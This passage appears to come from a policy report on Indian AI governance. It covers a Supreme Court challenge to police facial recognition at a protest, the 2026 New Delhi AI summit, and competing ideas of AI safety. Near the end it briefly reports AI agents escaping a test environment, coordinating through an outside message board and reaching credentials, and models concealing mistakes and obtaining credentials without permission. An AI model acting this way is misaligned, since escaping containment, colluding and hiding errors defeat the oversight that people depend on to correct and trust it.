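A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament from the same party as Ghosh, petitioned the Supreme Court directly on 28 July. The petition focuses on facial recognition and names CP PLUS and Dimension NXG as respondents, so the companies may have to explain what data they hold.

In *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) mainly argues that no statute lets the police collect biometric data from people at a lawful assembly. The closest is the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022, which covers people who are arrested, convicted, ordered by a court to give security for good behaviour, or held in preventive detention. Someone sitting at a protest is in none of these groups. Rahim also argues that the police had less intrusive ways to keep order, such as barricades, entry checks and ordinary video. Other petitioners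 are already challenging the 2022 Act in the Supreme Court.

Rahim asked the court to stop the police from using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law authorising it. As a fallback, Rahim asked that the police have to commission a data protection assessment before each deployment. Rahim also wants the police to disclose their databases, match thresholds and contracts, and to let people find out whether the system flagged them and apply for deletion. The companies would have to delete their copies and could not use protesters' faces to train their products.

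On 13 August the court agreed to hear the case alongside earlier petitions about the protest. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the court issued notice to the central government and the police commissioner.

### The August affidavit

The police replied in an affidavit, which the Supreme Court considered on 18 August, that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reports that 2,402 of the matches came from a database called Crime Kundli and 471 from police dossiers. The police linked 92 of the people to more than ten cases each and classed 47 as history-sheeters. They called the system a proportionate way to prevent crime and said officers would verify each match in the field before taking action.

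The affidavit also denied mass surveillance. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* quotes it as saying that the system does not "automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual" at the site. Mehta went further in court, saying that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals", according to Live Law's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026).

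Mehta's version cannot be right, because the software must check every face to identify the people who have records. It finds each face in the video, converts it into a template and compares that template with the database. The affidavit is worded more carefully. If the system deletes the template of anyone who does not match, the police could truthfully say that they keep no profile of that person. But they would still have scanned the person's face, and the original video might remain. Rahim's petition cites a press report in which a senior officer said that the police were following no rules on how long to keep footage from the protests.

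The description of the people identified is also doubtful. The police told the court that the system holds only people accused of serious offences, who have not necessarily been convicted. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* also reports that a special investigation team would examine only those among the 2,873 whose records involved serious offences such as murder and rape. That filter would be unnecessary if everyone on the list had such a record. The figure also does not show what people did at the protest, and attending with a record is not an offence.

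Mehta had given a broader account two weeks earlier, on 3 August. When a lawyer said the government had identified protesters by facial recognition alone, Mehta replied that it had used "social media and other things too" (Live Law, 2026). That reply was about protesters in general and did not limit identification to those with criminal records.

The police have a stronger argument when they say that the law allows them to hold the biometrics of people accused of crimes. This could justify the database, but it does not justify scanning everyone else to search it, and that is the strongest point in Rahim's case.

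### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A similarity score measures how close two templates are on a scale chosen by the software's maker. The threshold is the score at or above which the police treat two images as the same person. Measuring accuracy requires running the software on faces whose identities are known and counting the mistakes. An 80 per cent threshold therefore does not mean that 80 per cent of matches are correct, or that a person who scores 80 has an 80 per cent chance of being the person on file. A lower threshold identifies more of the people on the list but also flags more people who are not on it. BOOM puts the threshold for the smart glasses at between 60 and 80 per cent, and says there are no published error rates or independent audits for them.

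Rahim argues in the petition that the 80 per cent threshold is arbitrary and unvalidated. The lack of validation is the stronger criticism, since a threshold of 80 could be strict on one product and loose on another. Rahim also cites research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that error rates differ between demographic groups. An average error rate could therefore hide much higher rates for some people at a protest.

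Even accurate software can produce many false alarms when it searches a large crowd. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people pass the cameras, 100 of them are in the database, and the software correctly flags 90 of those 100. Each comparison between a face and another person's record has a one in ten million chance of a false match.

The software compares each face with every record, so even that small error rate can make a false match likely when the database is large. If the database has N records and the chance of a false match in one comparison is p, the chance that the software wrongly flags someone who isn't in it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to the smallest and largest database sizes reported for Delhi since 2025.

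| Hypothetical result | 20,000 records | 350,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database correctly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Chance of wrongly flagging each other person | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Other people wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | About 20 | About 340 |
| Share of all alerts that are wrong | About 18% | About 79% |

The same software goes from mostly right to mostly wrong because the list is longer. The example is simplified, since a longer list would probably include more of the crowd and produce more correct alerts too. It also assumes each person is scanned once, whereas cameras at a long sit-in scan people repeatedly and give the software more chances to make a mistake.

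None of this shows that most of the 2,873 matches were wrong. To judge that, the court would need the number of people scanned, the size of the database, the error rate at the chosen threshold and the number of matches that officers confirmed. The reported breakdown of the affidavit includes none of these. Field checks should catch some errors, but they can also lead officers to question people who have done nothing. An investigation by The Wire, cited by The News Minute, found that the police had relied solely on facial recognition to identify people accused in riot cases.

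### Where the case stands

On 18 August the Supreme Court said it would appoint a committee to examine the violence of 20 July, including whether the police used excessive force. The committee would settle only questions of fact, and the court would consider the constitutional questions about facial recognition after receiving the committee's report, according to The Pioneer's *SC orders probe into July 20 violence* (2026).

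*Student protests* (Suchitra Kalyan Mohanty, 2026) lists the five members: a former director of the Central Bureau of Investigation, a retired state police chief and three retired judges, led by the former Supreme Court judge R. Subhash Reddy. They are well qualified to investigate a baton charge but may need outside help to establish how a matching system performed or what data a vendor stored.

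In the last reported step, on 25 August, lawyers asked the court to change the committee's membership (The New Indian Express, *Plea mentioned in SC seeking reconstitution of committee*, 2026). The court had not ruled on facial recognition by then. Because it decided to wait for the committee, the police remain free to use the technology at other protests unless the court makes an interim order.

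### SFLC.in and the other groups

SFLC.in (2026) also called on the government to halt the surveillance. The statement attributes the equipment to the Delhi government, but Delhi Police answer to the central Home Ministry, so any policy change would have to come from there.

During the protest, SFLC.in challenged a related measure, the Home Ministry's suspension of mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar. It asked the Delhi High Court to quash the ministry's six orders, issued over seven days, arguing that they showed no public emergency and that the ministry had not considered narrower restrictions. SFLC.in withdrew the petition on 27 July, after the protest ended and the ministry restored the service, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the shutdown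 was legal. Short-lived measures are hard to challenge for this reason, and a ruling on stored biometric data may be easier to get because the data can outlast the protest.

In an older case, filed in 2020, SFLC.in and the Centre for Public Interest Litigation, a legal advocacy group, challenged three national surveillance systems in the Delhi High Court. SFLC.in says the systems, called the Central Monitoring System, NETRA and NATGRID, together let agencies intercept and monitor phone and internet traffic in bulk. The legal objection resembles Rahim's because both cases concern systems that collect information about people who aren't suspected of a crime.

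Rahim's petition also draws on work that other Delhi groups contributed to. It invokes the data protection principles of the Srikrishna committee, which Vidhi supported. It also cites *Shreya Singhal*, the free speech case in which the Centre for Communication Governance assisted, to argue that a measure that deters people from using a right harms the right itself. Attached to the petition is a 2022 NITI Aayog paper that warned of biased training, inadequate privacy protection and no way to complain about facial recognition. The paper is useful to Rahim because it shows that the government's own think tank had identified several of the risks more than three years before the police scanned the crowd at Jantar Mantar.

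IFF's contribution bears more directly on the facts in dispute. The petition relies on the 2022 RTI reply for the 80 per cent threshold and the limited purposes the police had described, though its main text does not name the applicant. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), Rahim also relies on an RTI reply about the missing privacy assessment, a failure that IFF had publicised. Without such replies, the court would have little besides press reports to check the police's account of their system against.

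## AI safety and the New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a week of meetings, talks and trade exhibits, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU discussed the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and governments and companies agreed that states should test new ones before release. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, shifted to public-interest AI, jobs and the environment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. In New Delhi, India made practical uses of AI in health, farming and education the main subject. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety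 in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's.

### Convening and advice

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) held 22 events between August 2025 and January 2026, eight in India and 14 abroad. Officials, executives, academics and civil society groups took part. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) summarises the results. India's foreign ministry was a partner in two of the events, Indian diplomatic missions in two more, and the Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of ORF's largest donor, in another two.

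Much of the discussion was about what developing countries could gain from AI. Participants in Cairo proposed one international fund for AI infrastructure and another for AI in more languages. A meeting in Johannesburg produced a plan for an AI Transparency Forum, modelled on the board that coordinates the world's financial regulators.

Yadav and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the series. They want local data protection laws with clear consent rules for training models on personal data. They want governments to plan AI infrastructure together with energy and water supplies. They also recommend more training for workers, wider use of digital public infrastructure, and coalitions of middle powers such as India, Brazil and Japan. They prefer flexible rules for particular uses of AI to fixed compliance requirements.

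Their most contestable recommendation is that India should use its "vast user base as a testbed" and export the products that work. A tool that works in India's many languages and stretched public services would probably be useful in other developing countries. But a failed test may harm patients or pensioners who never agreed to take part, and the recommendation includes no right to refuse and no compensation.

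The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) ran ten more events during the summit. Its *India AI Impact Summit Week* (2026) lists sessions on education, smart cities, data marketplaces and digital public infrastructure. ORF said the week would also cover how to scale AI safely, though none of the ten had safety in its title.

ORF expected its earlier meetings to contribute to the summit's declaration, which includes several of their themes, among them skills, energy use and access to AI. But ORF had chosen subjects that matched the government's priorities, so the overlap could equally mean that the government shaped ORF's programme.

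Carnegie India had a formal role as a "knowledge partner" to the summit's working group on economic growth and social good. It contributed to the group's main product, the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects for other countries to copy. It also partnered with ORF on an event in California about cooperation between rich and poor countries and another in Geneva about cyber resilience. At a separate Carnegie India event in New Delhi, speakers backed a shift in the AI debate from control to social impact, according to ThePrint's *Aadhaar, UPI & beyond*.

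Nidhi Singh presents the summit as a success in Carnegie India's April 2026 essay collection. About 600,000 people attended, and companies announced more than $200 billion of investment. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Neither promise covers dangerous capabilities, the subject of the companies' commitments in Seoul.

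Other essays in Singh and colleagues' collection are more critical. Adarsh Ranjan examines the data centres that much of the promised money would fund. Water use by India's data centres could rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and most existing centres are in cities that are already short of water. Developers can build one without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. Ranjan wants binding conditions on resource use before the building boom makes them harder to add.

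Konark Bhandari doubts that India should pursue full independence in computing power. Bhandari argues that it would gain more from controlling a part of the supply chain that other countries need, such as packaging and testing processors. Charukeshi Bhatt argues that extra datasets will not make AI inclusive if they come from government documents written in a style that nobody speaks. Bhatt proposes paying local speakers over the long term to record and check everyday language. Shruti Mittal and Singh suggest that the Global AI Impact Commons should record failed projects as well as successes, which would make it much more useful to a ministry deciding what to buy.

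### The joint report on harms in India

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) used the summit to draw attention to the harm AI was already doing in India. It worked with the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group, on a joint report, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, which came out days before the summit opened. The two groups collected press investigations, court petitions and academic studies, many of them about the state or the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

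A week before the summit, the BJP's Assam branch posted an AI-generated video of the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men. SFLC.in also tracks how Indian political parties use AI. The government of Maharashtra is developing software to identify suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh by their speech, although Bengali speakers on both sides of the border share dialects. The state's chief minister put its accuracy at 60 per cent. Since July 2025, pregnant women and new mothers have had to pass a face scan to collect food rations, and the workers who hand out the rations report that the app works badly in poor light and on weak connections. In Haryana, people lost their pensions because officials had wrongly recorded them as dead in a database of families.

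The report also includes evidence against using India as a testbed. One study of AI diagnostic tools in Indian healthcare found that practitioners collected training data while treating patients, and that poor and rural patients did not give free and informed consent. This supports IFF's earlier warning, in its critique of the Guidelines, that people who depend on public services could become test subjects.

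The two groups want binding law, outside audits and impact assessments, as IFF did in its comments on the January 2025 draft. They also call for clear liability when AI causes harm, consultation with the people affected before a public body uses AI in a high-risk decision, and a right to an explanation and a human review. They would ban predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, and facial recognition for mass surveillance. They want environmental assessments before anyone builds a data centre, which is close to Ranjan's position at Carnegie India.

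The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and IFF describe their work as an overview. It shows that these harms occur, but not how common they are. Some of the cases have little to do with AI. A database that lists a living pensioner as dead is dangerous whether or not it uses machine learning, so a law limited to AI might not help the pensioner. The oversight of government systems that the groups demand would cover more of their cases than an AI statute would.

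### Who organised the events

Apar Gupta, IFF's founder director, made a different criticism in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), which examined a programme of 793 public events. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions. Sinha (2026) credits the analysis to IFF in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* and similarly concludes that India ran the summit mainly as a trade event to attract investment.

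The percentages are only a rough guide. Gupta's article includes no dataset and gives no rules for sorting the events, so readers cannot tell how it counts sessions run jointly by a ministry and a company. It appeared the day before the summit opened and describes the planned programme. If the two categories do not overlap, about 200 events remain, but universities, think tanks and international bodies could be among their organisers, so this is not a count of civil society events. Without a matching count for the earlier summits, the figures cannot show that New Delhi was unusual.

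Counting events also gives a small workshop the same weight as a plenary, which probably understates Gupta's case. Chief executives had a roundtable and heads of government had a plenary, while rights groups and trade unions had no forum of similar prominence.

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) took part in the summit and criticised it afterwards. Before the summit, CCG and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups and academics, held meetings in several countries, including a full-day event on AI safety in New Delhi, according to the Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. Their main event, on 17 February, was an official part of the summit. The Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists representatives of seven governments, companies such as Google and Anthropic, and more than 100 civil society organisations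 and independent experts. Samir Saran of ORF and Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the Guidelines, were among its advisers.

A month later, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society had gained space but little influence. Two of the four authors work at CCG. The organisers had accredited civil society sessions, but they excluded civil society on the day of the Prime Minister's speech, and the panel discussions had no route to the main decisions. The paper proposes "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. It also criticises the summits for having no secretariat, no standard way to submit advice and no check on whether governments keep their promises.

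Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) is harsher, calling strong civil society engagement on rights "woefully absent from the start". That is hard to accept as a description of who attended, given CCG's event, but it fits CCG's complaint about who had influence.

### What the governments signed

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Early reports give lower totals because governments were still joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the number at 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later.

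The declaration's endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" new platforms and principles, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. No government promised money, a deadline or a law. The declaration has a section on "secure and trusted AI" but does not contain the terms "safety" or "human rights".

| Demand | Who made it | What the declaration contains |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties and liability for AI companies | IFF's joint report | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks" |
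| A ban on predictive policing and mass facial recognition | IFF's joint report | Nothing |
| Data protection laws with consent rules for AI training | ORF | Nothing |
| International funds for AI infrastructure and languages | Participants at ORF's Cairo event | No funds, but a voluntary charter on access to AI resources |
| Planning that links AI to energy and water supplies | ORF | Support for energy efficiency, with voluntary principles |
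| A way to track governments' promises | CCG and its partner, after the summit | Nothing |

IFF got none of its main demands. ORF's priorities fared better, but only as general aims, and its proposal on data protection disappeared.

There is still a good case for a broad voluntary agreement. The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this one, as did China and Russia. The American delegation at New Delhi strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally, as Singh and colleagues' collection records, so India would almost certainly have lost the American signature if it had insisted on binding duties. Developing countries also got their concerns onto the agenda of a summit series that the leading AI powers had dominated.

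Voluntary agreements can lead to lasting institutions. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but several countries set up AI safety institutes after it. Gupta cites a less encouraging precedent, the G20's framework for digital public infrastructure. India promoted the framework, which included commitments on human rights and transparency, but at around the same time it passed the DPDP Act, which gives the state wide exemptions.

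Bletchley had an advantage over New Delhi because governments there had agreed on a specific job, testing advanced models, that a new institute could do. The New Delhi declaration relies on shared collections of tools and examples, and Mittal and Singh warn that the Global AI Impact Commons will become unreliable without a permanent institutional home and stable funding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", a fair summary of what the governments signed.

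### What the groups mean by safety

IFF and its co-author see AI safety mainly as protection from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and the loss of welfare. They describe existential and catastrophic risks from advanced models as "speculative". They also report criticism that the early summits' focus on these risks drew attention away from privacy and fairness.

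ORF treats safety largely as a matter of reliable deployment. Participants in its meetings said there was no universal "gold standard" for AI safety and favoured testing each system for its particular use. Delegates at CCG's event took a broader view and wanted safety work to cover data collection, training, deployment and redress for people harmed by a system, with human rights as the standard.

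Carnegie India's writers do not share a single definition of AI safety. In Singh and colleagues' collection, Tejas Bharadwaj writes that the discussion has "gradually matured" from existential threats to making AI trustworthy, secure and reliable. That wording suggests that the concern about existential threats was a phase. But Bharadwaj also proposes that the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, discuss an international institution, like the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently. Such a body could test for dangerous capabilities as well as bias.

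IFF's argument about attention is reasonable, because officials have limited time and the people in its examples need help now. But it is an argument about priorities and provides no evidence that catastrophic risk is small. "Speculative" is also now a poor description of models escaping human control. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, worked together through an outside message board and reached credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that concealed mistakes and obtained credentials without permission. These incidents involved failures of control that researchers on catastrophic risk had warned about, though they were not catastrophes.

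ORF's approach has a different gap. A hospital can confirm that a chatbot gives sound advice in Hindi without learning whether the underlying model could help someone break into the hospital's network. Models need to be tested for their general capabilities as well as for particular uses.

Some measures would also address both kinds of concern. IFF's joint report recommends independent audits, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. All three would help expose a model with dangerous capabilities, although the report proposes them for other reasons.

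### The AI Safety Institute and frontier cyber risk

Carnegie India's scholars discussed a national AI safety institute before the government created one. In August 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) urged officials to convene a dialogue on whether India needed one. A month later, after talking to people in industry, government and civil society, Chaudhuri (2024) offered "a set of loose thoughts" on its design in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. Britain, the United States and Singapore had already set up institutes, so the Indian government had models and reasons to act besides Carnegie India's work.

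The government's AI Safety Institute is a network of institutions that works on testing, standards and evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute could help developing countries influence global safety norms but should also concentrate on India's own needs. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* called for an Indian institute, even though the country already had one.

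By then the government was paying more attention to advanced models, largely because of cybersecurity. In early July 2026 the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with AI's first problems but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks changed (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). Later that month he confirmed that India wanted access to Mythos, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software. According to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), American export restrictions were an obstacle. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, was instead using models with about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

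CERT-In later got access to Mythos and began testing it on limited data in an isolated environment, the Free Press Journal reported in *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). In November, Goswamy noted in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (2026) that India had disclosed its first cyber incident in which an AI agent rather than a person carried out the attack.

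Industry specialists disagree about what India should do next. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator with the power to investigate incidents and delay the release of an unsafe frontier model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, pointed out that India mostly uses models built elsewhere. Mangalwedhe would keep rules for model developers voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model or a system causes widespread harm in India, but favors binding rules for those who deploy AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services.

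Mangalwedhe's distinction resembles IFF's emphasis on how institutions use AI, while Padmanabhuni's regulator would cover the risks that IFF called speculative. But the joint report and Carnegie India's essays came out before this change in Indian policy. IFF's description of catastrophic risk dates from February 2026, and its view may have changed after the incidents that followed. SFLC.in's trackers and Vidhi's legislative work do not show where either organisation stands on catastrophic risk.
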